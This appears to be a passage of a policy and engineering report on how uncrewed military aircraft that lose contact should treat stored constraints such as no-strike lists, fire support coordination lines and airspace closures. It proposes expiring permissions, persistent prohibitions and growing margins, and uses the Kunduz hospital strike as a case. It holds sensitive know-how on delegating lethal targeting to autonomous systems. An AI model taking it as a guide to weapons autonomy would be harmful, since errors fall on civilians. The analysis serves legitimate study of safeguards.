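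After 72 hours, the group would switch to orders that state a broad intent and would work out the details with adjacent units. Mosaic Tiger's rule that last orders stand therefore covers only the first three days. From the fourth day, local commanders would have more discretion than before they lost contact.

### Authority that grows when contact fails

That switch follows from mission command, in which a commander sets out the purpose, desired result and acceptable risk, and trusts subordinates to choose how to achieve that result. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, trace it to the Prussian army about 150 years ago. In Australian doctrine, which they use for their definitions, mission command is impossible without a commander's intent, because that intent guides subordinates when no further orders arrive.

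The U.S. Air Force came to the idea late. For more than 45 years, its main rule for using air power was "centralized control, decentralized execution", under which a central headquarters directed missions and crews carried them out. In 2021 it replaced that rule with "centralized command, distributed control, and decentralized execution". Colonel Frederick Coleman's *Distributed Control* (2023) argued that the old rule had a glaring weakness because it gave no guidance for crews cut off from headquarters.

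In the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-0.1, Command and Control* (2025), centralized command means that one air commander remains responsible for the whole effort. Distributed control means that this commander gives subordinate commanders, such as the head of a wing, the authority to plan, prepare, execute and assess their own operations. Decentralized execution means that the people who carry out a mission can change their tasks, but not the mission's purpose, when circumstances require.

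Commanders can grant some of these powers in advance, which the doctrine calls conditions-based authorities. These often last for a limited time and appear in plans that an authorized commander has approved. For example, a plan might let a wing commander choose targets from an agreed list once the wing has been out of touch with the air operations center for six hours. The doctrine warns that too little authority may push subordinates to exceed their limits, and that too much may lead to chaotic, uncoordinated operations.

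Coleman wanted distributed control to become the everyday method and warned against treating it as a backup. The 2025 doctrine still prefers central control through the air operations center and uses distributed control only under certain conditions. However, the service continues to practise distributed control. *Connected to Win* (Henley, 2026) describes a large exercise in February that rehearsed the three-part arrangement for conditions in which communication "can no longer be guaranteed".

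Doctrine for people is therefore the opposite of a restrictive default for machines. The wing commander in the example may do more after six hours of silence than before, whereas a vehicle on the ladder may no longer fire after 30 minutes. People who favour wider discretion ask why losing contact should increase a commander's authority but reduce a vehicle's.

One reply is that the doctrine passes authority only to commanders with the staff, equipment and competence to use it, and has no provision for passing command authority to an aircraft. Local commanders can also be held to account for their decisions, as the officer in charge of a cut-off air defence battery can.

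Wider discretion leaves the prohibitions in place. The doctrine expects commanders to tell subordinates what they must and must not do before leaving the rest to them, and a wing commander out of contact still may not attack a hospital. If planners gave an uncrewed aircraft the same kind of discretion, it could choose among routes, tasks or targets only within its stored constraints.

Pilots can also use their discretion to do less. If a pilot's radio fails on the way to the radar, and the pilot remembers from the briefing that infantry were due to advance that morning, the pilot may reasonably conclude that the FSCL has moved and take the bombs home. A restrictive default would require this whenever contact was lost, whereas mission command leaves the decision to the pilot.

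### Writing intent for a machine

Recent proposals are meant to give uncrewed vehicles some of that judgement before take-off. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Corbett, writing for the Modern War Institute in 2025, starts from the U.S. Army's version of commander's intent, which includes the end state a commander wants and the key tasks needed to reach it. He focuses on the key tasks because they are the easiest part to turn into machine instructions.

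In his fictional example, a ground unit sends out small camera drones to find enemy equipment on a target list, and jamming cuts off contact with them. Each drone reverts to its key tasks. It flies in turn to the areas where planners expect the equipment, compares what its camera sees with the list, and estimates the coordinates of any match, using motion sensors and its own mapping if satellite navigation has failed. It then flies back towards the place where it lost contact until it can report and receive new instructions.

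The drones in this example don't attack anything. Corbett says the use of lethal force without explicit human approval is debated, and he considers non-lethal missions less of a problem. He says that the necessary technologies exist but that no single military system combines them. Little research has tried to convert written military orders into tasks for a machine.

*Synthesized Command & Control* proposes building the commander's intent and operating limits into AI systems, so that human authority does not depend on occasional intervention. Oktenli's article for the Modern War Institute mentions another proposal, to load vehicles with abort rules and conditions for continuing, rerouting, waiting or engaging. *Cockpit or Command Center?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that uncrewed jets accompanying crewed fighters should act with initiative within the limits of the mission.

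These writers would mostly encode conditional instructions, such as going to the next search area if jamming cuts the link, or recording a target's position if it matches the list. The 2025 Air Force doctrine excludes "if this, then you can do that" arrangements from decentralized execution, in which subordinates are expected to respond to events that nobody predicted. Corbett's key tasks are closer to a longer order with more branches than to a commander's intent. They are less flexible as a result but easier to test, and Corbett recommends specific, close-ended tasks to keep people involved.

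Software that finds its own solutions could come closer to initiative. In *A Rulebook for Surprises* (2026), Greg Search, a test pilot who was the first in the Air Force to operate the YFQ-42A, one of its new uncrewed combat jets, notes that traditional aircraft follow fixed, pre-approved actions when they lose contact, whereas a trained software agent may do something its operator did not expect. He regards this as the reason to buy aircraft flown by such agents, and argues that a service unwilling to allow them that freedom should buy remote-controlled drones or missiles instead.

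Search's own experience shows why that latitude is hard to grant to an aircraft out of contact. On the software's first live flight aboard one of these jets, the agent was meant to hold a height and speed inside a defined area. It made an inappropriate turn, and Search took over and put the aircraft on a pre-planned heading. An operator who has lost the link cannot step in this way. Search wants the Air Force to estimate the probability of errors for each task, and to rate a task as harder for the agent when an operator has little time to give commands. By that measure, any task is hardest when the operator cannot give commands at all. Even the fully autonomous missions he foresees would leave target selection and weapons to people.

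Mission command also depends on trust between people. In Moody Air Force Base's *Airmen showcase mission command during Mosaic Tiger 26-1*, the wing's chief of staff said it works only if airmen understand the commander's intent and have the trust to decide for themselves. Hepworth and colleagues rate several principles of mission command "Yes and No" for machines, depending on the machine's role and the setting. They still favour more delegation, and argue that insisting on human control of each action assumes simple machines and close supervision. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, by contrast, says that current systems cannot accurately interpret intent or weigh consequences morally. It says people must be able to intervene and stop them at every level, a condition that a vehicle out of contact cannot meet.

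Discretion also weakens the argument that a vehicle carrying on without contact is predictable. A vehicle that may choose its own route is the kind of aircraft that needed 15 miles of clearance in the George Mason simulation. The LeMay Center sees similar drawbacks in decentralizing air operations generally. Local units learn by trying things, so commanders must be able to survive their failures, and a decentralized force typically needs more aircraft to respond as quickly as a centrally directed one.

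### Carrying on to the radar

If the aircraft in the example follows its last orders, it arrives at 08:15 and bombs the radar, which now lies 2 km short of the FSCL, without coordinating with anyone. Headquarters staff have known its destination and arrival time since 07:00, so when the land commander moves the line at 07:40, they have 35 minutes to ask for troops to stay away from the radar until the strike is over.

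The land commander could also have agreed before take-off to a strike at those coordinates between 08:10 and 08:20, wherever the line was by then. The attack would then have been coordinated even though the aircraft's stored line was out of date. But the land commander would have had to keep troops away from that ground for those ten minutes, even if a chance came up to seize it early.

Carrying on would also have avoided the artillery fire that an aircraft turning back at 07:00 would have met. An aircraft that went on to the radar and then retraced its route would reach the closed block at about 10:10, more than two hours after it reopened. This timing is luck, since on another day the firing might start at 10:00.

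The clinic is harder to deal with. Headquarters adds it to the no-strike list at 07:20, 55 minutes before the strike, but cannot tell the aircraft. Staff might telephone the clinic if somebody notices that it is near the silent aircraft's target. The risk to patients 400 metres away depends on the bomb's size and accuracy. A planner who allows for a lost link can choose a smaller bomb, which gives some protection even to buildings that nobody has listed yet.

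The effect of wider discretion depends on what it covers. An aircraft following Corbett's reconnaissance model would photograph the radar at 08:15 and fly back towards the point where it lost contact, arriving at about 09:30 if the link had not recovered sooner. Staff could then check the radar's position against the new line and the new list. The aircraft would not have bombed anything, but the radar might have moved in the 75 minutes since the photograph.

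Suppose that the aircraft is allowed to attack, that its instructions are to stop the enemy from tracking aircraft in the area that morning, and that the radar has moved by the time the aircraft arrives. An aircraft limited to its last orders would have no radar to attack. The advantage of wider discretion is that the aircraft could search for the radar, but it might find it parked beside the clinic. The stored list shows an ordinary building there, so an attack would break none of the constraints on board. A pilot might notice ambulances at the door and hold off, but software would do so only if its designers had trained it to recognise ambulances and made them a reason to stop.

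No order, intent or delegated authority written before 07:20 could have mentioned the clinic. Planners could bar the aircraft from attacking anywhere staff had not examined before take-off. That would protect the clinic from an attack on the relocated radar, but it would leave the aircraft little discretion beyond its last orders.

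## The case for a different rule for each kind of constraint

Restrictive defaults and last orders both apply one rule to every constraint on board when contact fails. On the morning of the strike, neither worked well for every constraint. Turning back spared the clinic but took the aircraft into the artillery's rockets, while carrying on avoided the rockets but put a bomb 400 metres from the clinic. On an intermediate view, designers should set a separate rule for each kind of constraint, because the no-strike list, the FSCL and the airspace measures go out of date in different ways.

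Remote driving has the same difficulty, because stopping is not always safe when a car loses its connection to a remote operator. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) points out that sudden braking can cause harm, since the operator can no longer intervene and the driver behind has no warning.

### Why a cut-off copy forces a choice

Databases that keep copies of one record on several machines face a similar problem. Gilbert and Lynch (2002) proved in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services* that such a system cannot guarantee both consistency and availability if the network can lose messages. Consistency means the machines behave as though there were a single copy, so anyone who reads a record after a change sees the change. Availability means every working machine eventually answers every request it receives.

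To prove this, suppose the network is cut into two halves, and the record is changed in one half and then read in the other. No message has crossed the gap, so the machine in the second half is in the same state as if the record had never changed. If it must answer, it can only give the old value.

In the example, headquarters is one half and the aircraft is the other. Staff add the clinic to the no-strike list at 07:20, and the aircraft's software looks up the building at 08:15. It can return the stored answer, "not protected", which is now wrong, or return no answer and block the attack. Carrying on with the stored answer keeps availability but gives up consistency, and a ban on releasing weapons does the reverse.

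Gilbert and Lynch showed that the dilemma remains even when all the machines' timers run at the same rate and the network either delivers each message within a known time or loses it. Timers do let a machine work out that a message is missing, so it can restrict old answers to periods when the network is failing. Gilbert and Lynch also defined a weaker guarantee that allows old answers during a failure but requires the system to catch up within a set time after messages start getting through again. That time limit starts only when the link returns, so it does not limit how old a vehicle's data may become while it is out of contact.

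*The CAP theorem*, a set of University of Washington lecture notes, warns that the proof relies on specific definitions and that people usually misread the theorem as advice to pick any two of three properties. The narrower result that was proved is enough here, because it needs only one change and one look-up. It also leaves designers free to choose differently for different records.

An aircraft in flight needs an answer about airspace, even an old one, so rules about movement have to favour availability, while rules about weapons can favour consistency.

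### Permissions that run out

Computer scientists have a standard tool, the lease, for managing a copy that may lose contact with its original. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) defines a lease as a contract that gives its holder specified rights over property for a limited time. The paper discusses workstations that keep copies of files from a central server. The server sends a file with a lease of, say, ten seconds, and the workstation may use its copy without asking until the lease ends. After that it must check with the server.

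The server, in turn, may not change the file until every leaseholder has agreed or its lease has run out. If a workstation crashes or drops off the network, the server waits for the lease to end and then makes the change.

Suppose the aircraft's permission to attack the radar is a 30-minute lease (an invented figure) that headquarters keeps renewing while the link works. Changes take 15 minutes to get from approval to the vehicle. If the link fails at 07:00, the aircraft can rely only on what headquarters had approved by 06:45, so its lease ends at 07:15. A land commander who wants to move the FSCL at 07:05 has to wait ten minutes. At 07:40 the commander can move it immediately, even though nobody has heard from the aircraft for 40 minutes.

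Both sides have to know the expiry time for this to work. A timer known only to the vehicle's designers would still stop the attack, but the land commander couldn't plan around it. For Gray and Cheriton, the general attraction of leases is that people with reasonably accurate clocks can draw conclusions from the passage of time even without communication.

The clocks are therefore a weak point. If the holder's clock runs slow, it will keep using a lease after it has expired on the server. A drift of a few seconds hardly matters to a 30-minute permission, but if a vehicle gets its time from satellite navigation, the jamming that cut its link may also block that signal.

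An expiry time on an aircraft's permission to attack protects less against changes that headquarters doesn't control. Patients may arrive at a clinic before the lease ends, and headquarters cannot make them wait. The "time-to-live" on internet address records has a similar limitation, because it restricts how long other machines may keep a copy while the owner remains free to change the original. An expiry time limits how long a mistake can last but doesn't prevent one.

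The argument for last orders has a computing counterpart too. The later version of the Andrew file system, according to Gray and Cheriton, in effect used leases that never ended and relied on the server to report changes. If the server could not reach a workstation, it changed the file anyway and left the workstation using the old copy. A check every ten minutes limited how long that could last, but an aircraft without a link cannot make such a check.

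Gray and Cheriton set the length of a lease by how often the data changes. Files that are widely read but rarely edited can have longer leases, while a file that many users keep changing might have a lease of zero, so that every use requires a fresh check. A weapon with a zero lease on its permission to fire could fire only with a live link. On a vehicle, the right length also depends on how much a lapsed permission would harm the mission.

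Some robots already on sale use different rules for different constraints. Boston Dynamics' Spot, for example, has one timer for who may command it and another for whether its motors may run. Under the company's *Lease Service*, a program controlling the robot must keep sending a "keep-alive" signal. If the signal stops for long enough, the robot's software marks the lease as stale and another program can take control. *Robot Services* describes a separate software stop with its own check-ins and timeout. According to the company's *release notes*, a later service brings together Spot's responses to lost communications. But a robot on the ground can usually stop where it is, which a fixed-wing aircraft cannot do.

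### Why prohibitions can stay

A lease is one way to end a permission, but it doesn't settle which constraints need an ending. The CALM theorem helps with that question. *Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2019) explains that a program can give consistent results on several machines, without the machines waiting for confirmation from one another, only if later information never reverses its earlier conclusions.

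Their examples come from databases and memory management. If two transactions are each waiting for the other to finish, they are stuck, and once a machine has seen this, no later message can make it untrue. But before a machine clears a piece of memory because nothing refers to it any more, it has to hear from every other machine, since a message still on its way may contain a reference.

A vehicle can act on "This building is on the no-strike list" no matter how many messages it has missed, as with the stuck transactions. But one missing message can make "Nothing forbids this attack" false, as with the unused memory. This is why vehicles should keep prohibitions indefinitely and let permissions expire. *A Preliminary Model of Coordination-free Consistency* (2025) gives a more general proof of the theorem.

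The analogy is imperfect because headquarters can withdraw a prohibition. A vehicle that misses the withdrawal usually misses only an opportunity, but if the prohibition covered airspace, the outdated constraint can leave the vehicle without a permitted route home.

A prohibition with an end time also contains a permission. If an order closes a block of airspace until 08:00, the aircraft may enter from then. Headquarters may extend the closure while the aircraft is out of contact, so a careful design would put an expiry time on that permission too. Planners would then need to store a second route home, in case the aircraft still has to treat the block as closed.

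### The rule in six steps

The following rule combines these ideas with others from civil aviation and weapons policy:

1. Stamp every constraint with a version number, the time at which staff last confirmed it, and an expiry time.
2. Keep prohibitions until headquarters withdraws them, and let permissions end at their expiry times.
3. Load the changes that staff have already planned, with their start times.
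4. Widen the margin around a line as the stored copy ages, at a rate chosen for that line.
5. Let onboard sensors tighten a constraint but never loosen one.
6. When a permission ends, fall back to a minimum set of tasks that planners wrote down before launch.

Civil drone rules in the European Union already require part of the stamp. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/664* (2021) covers airspace where drones fly with the support of digital traffic services. Providers of these services must send operators the current restrictions, along with the time of the update and a version number, a valid time, or both. They must also keep checking existing flight permissions against new restrictions and change or withdraw those permissions where necessary. Changing or withdrawing a permission depends on reaching the operator.

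The timestamp should record when somebody last checked the fact, because a publication time can make old information look new. Monzon Baeza (2026), in *Decision Age*, similarly warns that a time recorded after a surveillance sensor's data is processed hides the processing delay. Nikou et al. (2026), in *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action*, studied vehicles that ask roadside infrastructure for privileged access. The system refreshes its evidence about each vehicle at intervals, so the evidence may already be a full interval old when a request arrives.

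Version numbers help catch mistakes made before take-off. In a shopping system that Hellerstein describes, the checkout message lists every earlier change to the basket, and the server waits until it has them all. An attack order could similarly name the version of the no-strike list it relies on, and the weapon would stay locked if the aircraft held an older list or none. The gunship at Kunduz took off without the list in its computers, which such a check might have caught. The check would not detect a version issued after the order.

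Expiry times can vary with the harm a permission could do. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) does this for software agents, which may hold permission to read data for 60 minutes but permission to change it for only 20. An aircraft might keep permission to take photographs for the whole flight but lose permission to fire much sooner. In a second article for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli argues that a machine may act alone when the stakes are low and the action is reversible, as in collecting more sensor data, but that a strike near protected infrastructure needs a person's approval. He wants the mechanism that enforces this to be outside the AI system, so that nobody can alter it by manipulating the AI's inputs.

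Planned changes are easier to store because armies already draw up some control measures in advance and activate them by message. A vehicle that may miss the message needs a set time to apply the change instead. If staff expect an advance between 07:30 and 09:00, the aircraft should apply the new FSCL from 07:30. A planned loosening of a constraint should wait for confirmation, because events may have delayed it.

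For margins, Monzon Baeza supplies a useful calculation. He divides the distance at which defenders must react by the greatest speed of the threat, which gives the age at which information becomes too old to use. With a 100-metre perimeter and a patrol boat moving at about 30 knots, that is roughly 6.5 seconds. The same sum run the other way gives a safety margin:

margin = greatest speed × age of the information

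Suppose troops can advance at no more than 6 km/h, which is another invented number. The margin beyond the FSCL then grows by 6 km for every hour since the last confirmation. The radar is 3 km beyond the line, so it stays outside the margin for 30 minutes, the length of the lease used earlier. A target 12 km beyond the line stays outside the margin for two hours.

A growing margin suits troops because they have to cross the ground between one position and the next. It would add little protection around a block of airspace, because headquarters closes or reopens the block in one step and its edge does not move gradually. Under this rule, airspace boundaries would keep a fixed 0.5 km margin, so the 4 km corridor on the way home would stay open.

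A vehicle can safely tighten its constraints based on sensor data because a sighting adds information. If its camera detects ambulances outside a building, that is a reason not to attack the building, but failing to detect any proves little. Oktenli's exception for targets that several independent sensors confirm makes sense when the doubt is about the target itself, but no sensor on the aircraft can detect where the land commander has moved a line.

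Some drone software already makes constraints harder to loosen than to tighten. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) describes a system that lets a language model command a drone. Clearing the drone's stored boundary in flight requires a second request with a short-lived confirmation code, but an order to land or return needs no code.

Oktenli's minimum functions, such as sensing and relaying data, would work as the last step as long as they include a way to get home. The conditions for regaining an expired permission once the link returns are a separate problem, partly because an enemy can interfere with the link.

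### The six steps on the morning of the strike

The table applies the rule, with invented settings, to the aircraft that lost its link at 07:00. The FSCL margin grows at 6 km/h from 06:45, and an attack can rely on the no-strike list for six hours after the list was last confirmed. The artillery unit asked for its closure before the data load was finalized at 05:30, so the closure is on board. Nobody loaded the new FSCL or the reopening of the closed zone.

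| Time | Change | What the rule does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 07:20 | A clinic joins the no-strike list | The stored list is still within its six hours, so only a sensor could help | Missed, unless the camera software recognises a clinic |
| 07:30 | Artillery closes a block on the route home until 08:00 | The aircraft applies the stored closure | Caught, but missed if the request came after 05:30 |
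| 07:40 | The FSCL moves 5 km forward | The margin passes the radar at 07:15 and is 9 km wide by 08:15 | Caught |
| 07:50 | A closed zone reopens | The aircraft keeps the prohibition | Missed, at the cost of a detour |

The aircraft arrives at 08:15 with its weapons locked, photographs the radar and flies home. If it had turned back at 07:00, the stored closure would have kept it out of the block from about 07:40 until the rocket fire ended at 08:00.

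The clinic escapes only because the radar happens to be near the front. If the same radar and clinic were 20 km beyond the old line, the 9 km margin would not reach them. The list would be in date, the weapon would be unlocked, and the bomb would fall 400 metres from a clinic that is not in the aircraft's data.

A one-hour expiry time on the list would prevent that attack, because the permission would end at 07:45. It would also prevent every other attack after 07:45, including those on targets miles from any building, so it would be little different from a general ban on releasing weapons after an hour.

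Separate rules help most when the target is distant and nothing near it has changed. If there is no clinic beside the radar 20 km out, the aircraft can attack the radar at 08:15, but a ladder that bans weapons release after 30 minutes would have prevented the attack. The gain comes from the FSCL, because planners can estimate how fast troops move but have no comparable way to estimate how far a new clinic could be from the old ones.

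### Where the rule is weak

Staff can load alternatives only for changes they expect. They might foresee an advance or a barrage, but probably not a charity's decision to open a clinic. A planned change can also fail to happen. If the troops stall at 07:30, an aircraft that has switched to the new FSCL holds fire over ground that no friendly soldier has reached.

Setting expiry times requires data that may not exist. Gray and Cheriton recommended an expiry time of ten seconds based on traffic they recorded on a working file system, but their record covered only one workstation, so they had to estimate the effect of many users sharing a file. Planners would need similar records of how often no-strike lists and coordination lines change in the kind of fighting they expect. Without those records, the six hours in the table is a guess, even though the software enforces it exactly.

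Conditions that each look reasonable can also add up to a ban. A permission that depends on several dated constraints lasts only until the first one expires. Monzon Baeza found the same effect in a simulated port with six sensors. When any one sensor could raise an alarm, the evidence behind it was 0.75 seconds old on average. When all six had to agree, the average rose to 7.10 seconds with the same sensors and links. If a rule needs every source and one stops reporting, the system can never satisfy it.

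He proposes finding out which source sets the age of the decision. When five of the six sensors were required, two of them set it in 70% of cases, and improving the cameras would have made almost no difference. For the radar in the example, the deciding constraint is the FSCL, so extending the no-strike list's time limit from six hours to twelve would not give the aircraft any more time.

Layered rules are also hard to test. If each of four constraints can be fresh, ageing or expired, there are 81 combinations, even without planned changes or sensor reports. The European drone standard described in iTeh Standards' *Aerospace series* recommends tests for loading and updating zone data. Those tests cover only one kind of constraint, whereas the corridor in the earlier example disappeared because two sensible rules interacted.

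A commander must also be able to predict what the aircraft will do. The time-based steps help, because headquarters has its own copy of the data load and can work out which permissions have ended. It cannot work out what the aircraft's camera has detected, so the sensor step makes the aircraft less predictable, even though that step can only restrict what the aircraft does. One aid, suggested in Oktenli's Modern War Institute article on regaining permissions, is for designers to list everything that must currently be true for each action, from navigating to attacking. Lawyers and commanders could then examine the list before the weapon enters service.

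There is little published evidence for expiring permissions on vehicles. Gray and Cheriton measured leases on file servers, and the work on shorter leases for riskier actions concerns software agents. *Federated Single-Agent Robotics* (2026) says that robots' authority to make requests of one another should not be permanent, but it is a framework for cooperating robots. Nikou et al. come closer to a real vehicle, but their vehicle is in contact with the infrastructure when it makes its request. Monzon Baeza's port uses no data from an operational system.

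Nobody appears to have published a trial of separate expiry times on a vehicle that had lost its link. A first test could use a simulated aircraft and would not need a weapon. Testers could cut the aircraft's link, then change its constraints, and fly the same mission under a simple return rule, under its last orders and under the six steps.

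## How often constraints change while a vehicle is out of reach

The six-hour limit on the no-strike list in the last example was a guess, and any expiry time will be a guess until somebody counts how often the lists and lines change. That count also matters to the wider disagreement over whether a vehicle should carry on after losing contact. If constraints seldom change during a flight, a vehicle takes little risk by carrying on and usually gives up its mission unnecessarily by turning back. But if they change every hour or so, even a short loss of contact is a good reason to hold fire.

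### How old the copy is

Engineers who work on communication networks measure staleness by "age of information". Kaul, Yates and Gruteser asked in 2012 how often a source should send status updates, and later work such as *The Age of Information in Networks* (2018) cites their paper. In *Update or Wait* (2016), the age at time t is

age(t) = t − U(t),

where U(t) is the moment at which the sender generated the newest update that has arrived. The clock therefore starts when headquarters compiles the update, before the vehicle receives it. The strike aircraft's data described the rules as they stood at 06:45, so at 08:15 they were 90 minutes old, although the aircraft had been out of contact for only 75.

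A message that the rules have not changed still lowers the age of the vehicle's information, because it confirms the rules as of a later time. A second copy of the same update doesn't lower the age, because it confirms nothing later than the first copy did.

A copy of a constraint can be old and still correct. At 08:15 everything on board was 90 minutes old, but only three items were wrong: the no-strike list had been wrong for 55 minutes, the FSCL for 35 and the closed zone for 25. Network researchers call the time a copy has been wrong its "age of incorrect information" (the term appears in the references of *How Costly Was That (In)Decision?* (2023)). Staff can work it out afterwards by comparing the copy with the original. An aircraft without a link has only its own copy, so it has to estimate the chance of an error from the age of its data and how often such constraints usually change.

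### The chance that something has changed

Suppose that relevant changes arrive at random, at a steady average rate and independently of one another. Over a very short interval, the chance of no change is one minus the rate times the interval. Multiplying those chances together over the whole period gives the chance that at least one change has happened since the last update:

p = 1 − exp(−rate × age)

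The rate counts only changes that affect this vehicle's route or target. In a hypothetical theatre, staff make 200 changes a day, and 0.2% of them affect a given aircraft. That is 0.4 relevant changes a day, or 0.0167 an hour. After six hours, the probability p of at least one relevant change is about 9.5%. If the data were already four hours old when the link failed, they are ten hours old after six hours without contact, and p is about 15%. For the strike aircraft at 08:15, with data 90 minutes old, p is 2.5%.

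The result depends mostly on the 0.2% share of changes that are relevant to the aircraft. An aircraft with one fixed target and one route needs only a small part of its data to be right. If planners let it search a wide area and choose among targets, many more changes become relevant. If the share rises to 2%, the chance of a missed change after six hours rises from 9.5% to 63%. Planners can therefore estimate before take-off how much risk they add by giving an unreachable vehicle wider discretion.

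The formula also gives an expiry time for the data. The earlier comparison of a wrongful strike with a missed one gave invented thresholds of 5% for a target that cannot be attacked later and 1% for one that usually can. At 0.0167 relevant changes an hour, the chance that the data are out of date reaches 1% after 36 minutes and 5% after a little over three hours. These times are somewhat too short, because some of the changes only loosen a constraint or affect the route home. If half of them do not affect whether the strike is lawful, both times double.

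### Busy days and quiet days

The formula holds only if changes come at a steady rate and independently of each other, which they don't in a war. A ground advance moves the FSCL, brings artillery fire that closes airspace, and leaves wounded people who need somewhere to go, so one decision by a land commander can lead to several changes within the hour. With the invented rate above, the chance of three or more relevant changes in 90 minutes is about one in 400,000. The invented morning had three, which would not be a great coincidence if the same advance caused them all.

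Plans also change in clusters because their parts depend on one another. The U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), a study of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, found that changes "tended to cascade" through the air tasking order. Raids combined several types of aircraft, so a planner who changed one part had to adjust the others.

Some constraint changes bunch together on a schedule. A new order takes effect at the same hour every day, and a vehicle out of contact at that hour misses a whole set of new rules unless it already carries them. The start of a planned phase, such as a river crossing, has the same effect on a larger scale.

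The clearest figures on bunching concern weather. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), which lists statistics for the first 30 days of the Iraq war, 65% of the sorties cancelled for weather fell within three days. A cancelled sortie doesn't itself change a constraint, though staff may have to reassign its target and airspace. As an illustration, if relevant constraint changes bunched in the same way and still averaged 0.4 a day, each of the three busy days would have 2.6 changes and each of the other 27 about 0.16.

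| Age of the data | Chance of a missed change, steady rate | Quiet day | Busy day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours | 2.5% | 1.0% | 15% |
| 6 hours | 9.5% | 3.8% | 48% |
| 10 hours | 15% | 6.3% | 66% |

The steady rate is wrong for every day of the month. It also understates the risk for vehicles that have lost contact, because links are more likely to fail when the fighting is heavy and the enemy is jamming. If 65% of lost links also fell on the three busy days, a vehicle silent for six hours would have about a 32% chance of having missed a change, more than three times the chance calculated from the steady rate.

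Planners should therefore take the rate of constraint changes from the current phase of the operation and load it with the other data before take-off. They would have to predict which days will be busy, which they can usually do for their own side's offensives but often not for the enemy's.

### What staff counted in two wars

The U.S. Air Force estimated that in the 2003 war, airspace staff managed about 1,200 airspace control measures a day and made about 12 changes a day to the airspace control order. An aircraft out of contact for six hours would have missed about three of those changes, most of them irrelevant to it. The chance that it held an outdated measure depends on how many measures each change revised, which can't be determined from the published figure. If each change revised one measure, 1% of the measures changed daily, and an aircraft relying on ten of them (an invented number)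 would have had a 2.5% chance of holding a wrong one after six hours, compared with 39% if each change revised 20.

It also leaves out closures that never reached the order. Over the same 30 days, staff cleared airspace 414 times for ATACMS, a long-range Army missile, and an estimated 750 times for Tomahawk cruise missiles. That is about 39 a day, more than three times the number of changes to the order. Planners probably wrote many of these into the daily order beforehand, and controllers may have handled others by radio alone. An aircraft without a link would have missed any that were handled only by radio.

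Targets changed too. The coalition flew 156 missions against time-sensitive targets (enemy leaders, terrorists and weapons of mass destruction) and used aircraft already in the air for another 686 against dynamic targets, a total of 28 missions a day. This is a minimum for strikes tasked after take-off. The true share is hard to find because nearly four-fifths of the points that aircraft hit belonged to close air support, which is given to troops in contact with the enemy, or to kill-box missions, in which aircraft look for targets inside an assigned block of ground. Pilots on these missions may take off with an area and no particular target, but nobody changed their orders in flight.

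This distinction matters less for an uncrewed aircraft. An aircraft sent to support troops needs their positions at the moment of the attack, which no copy made before take-off contains. Most of the points struck in 2003 were of a kind for which the stored data would have been too sparse to rely on, even if none of it had changed. A strike on a fixed radar is an easier case, and the formula suits it better.

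The officers who compiled these numbers called them an initial listing of the best available data and marked several as estimates. The numbers also come from a three-week war in which no air base under the coalition air commander had a significant communications outage.

Twelve years earlier, staff in Riyadh had kept a logbook of changes to the air tasking order, and the 1993 survey tabulated changes to sorties, targets and timings for each of the war's 43 days. Such totals overstate how often the constraints on an out-of-contact vehicle change, because some changes to the order, such as cancelled sorties, don't move a boundary or protect a building. Lieutenant General Royal Moore, who commanded the Marine air units, deliberately put far more sorties into the order than he needed so that aircraft were always available, then cancelled many of them.

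The 1991 records are more useful for judging how old the data were at the start of a flight. The air commander's staff aimed to get the order to units 12 hours before it took effect. On 23 January, a week into the war, Vice Admiral Stanley Arthur complained that its lateness had been "driving all of us to distraction" since the third day. His carriers had no terminals for the Air Force's planning system, so aircraft flew the order out to them every day. Two squadrons on the same day's order could therefore have started with data of quite different ages, even if both had working radios.

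### The line and the list

The 2003 airspace figures do not include how long an FSCL change took to reach every force, or how often staff revised the no-strike list. The attack on the radar depended on both the FSCL and the no-strike list, and each needs a different measure.

For the FSCL, the number to find is the notice that the land commander gives. If the commander always announces a move two hours ahead, a vehicle whose data are less than two hours old already holds every move now in force. The formula becomes

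p = 1 − exp(−rate × (age − notice))

when the age exceeds the notice, and p is zero otherwise. Suppose the line moves four times a day on average. Without notice, data 90 minutes old have a 22% chance of showing the line in the wrong place. With two hours' notice they have none. After six hours the difference is much smaller, 63% against 49%.

Announcing a move ahead of time means the land commander must either forecast the advance or hold it back until the announced time. If the commander then cancels the move, an aircraft that is out of contact will still act on the announcement. This error is mostly harmless when the announced move was forward, because the aircraft holds back over ground where it could have attacked.

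Additions to the no-strike list cluster in space as well as time. In an invented example, staff add 20 places a day across a theatre of 100,000 square kilometres, and only those within 500 metres of the target matter. If the places were spread evenly, the chance that one appeared near the target within six hours would be about 0.004%. If the target were instead in a besieged town of 50 square kilometres where charities open two clinics or shelters a day, the chance would be about 0.8%, some 200 times higher. A six-hour expiry time for the list could be far too strict over open desert and too loose over the town, so planners might do better to set it by area.

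Both calculations leave out the delay before anyone reports the new clinic to the staff who keep the list, so they count only changes headquarters already knows about. Much of the trouble in the two attacks described next came from a gap between what somebody knew and what reached the people or the weapon. Neither attack involved an uncrewed aircraft that had lost its link.

### Kunduz: a correct record that did not reach the aircraft

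According to U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, Doctors Without Borders had given several U.S. officials the hospital's correct coordinates, and staff had entered them properly in the no-strike database at headquarters. The crew of the American gunship that attacked the hospital on 3 October 2015 had no ready access to that database during the attack.

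Nobody loaded the list before take-off, and it could not be sent in flight because the data system broke down. The breakdown happened during refuelling and also hindered the crew's contact with mission command and their live video, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Lessons Learned Vignette*. In Defense Daily's *Faulty radio communication contributed to deadly C-130 attack on Afghan hospital*, General Votel blamed one radio system and its antenna and said he knew of no wider fault.

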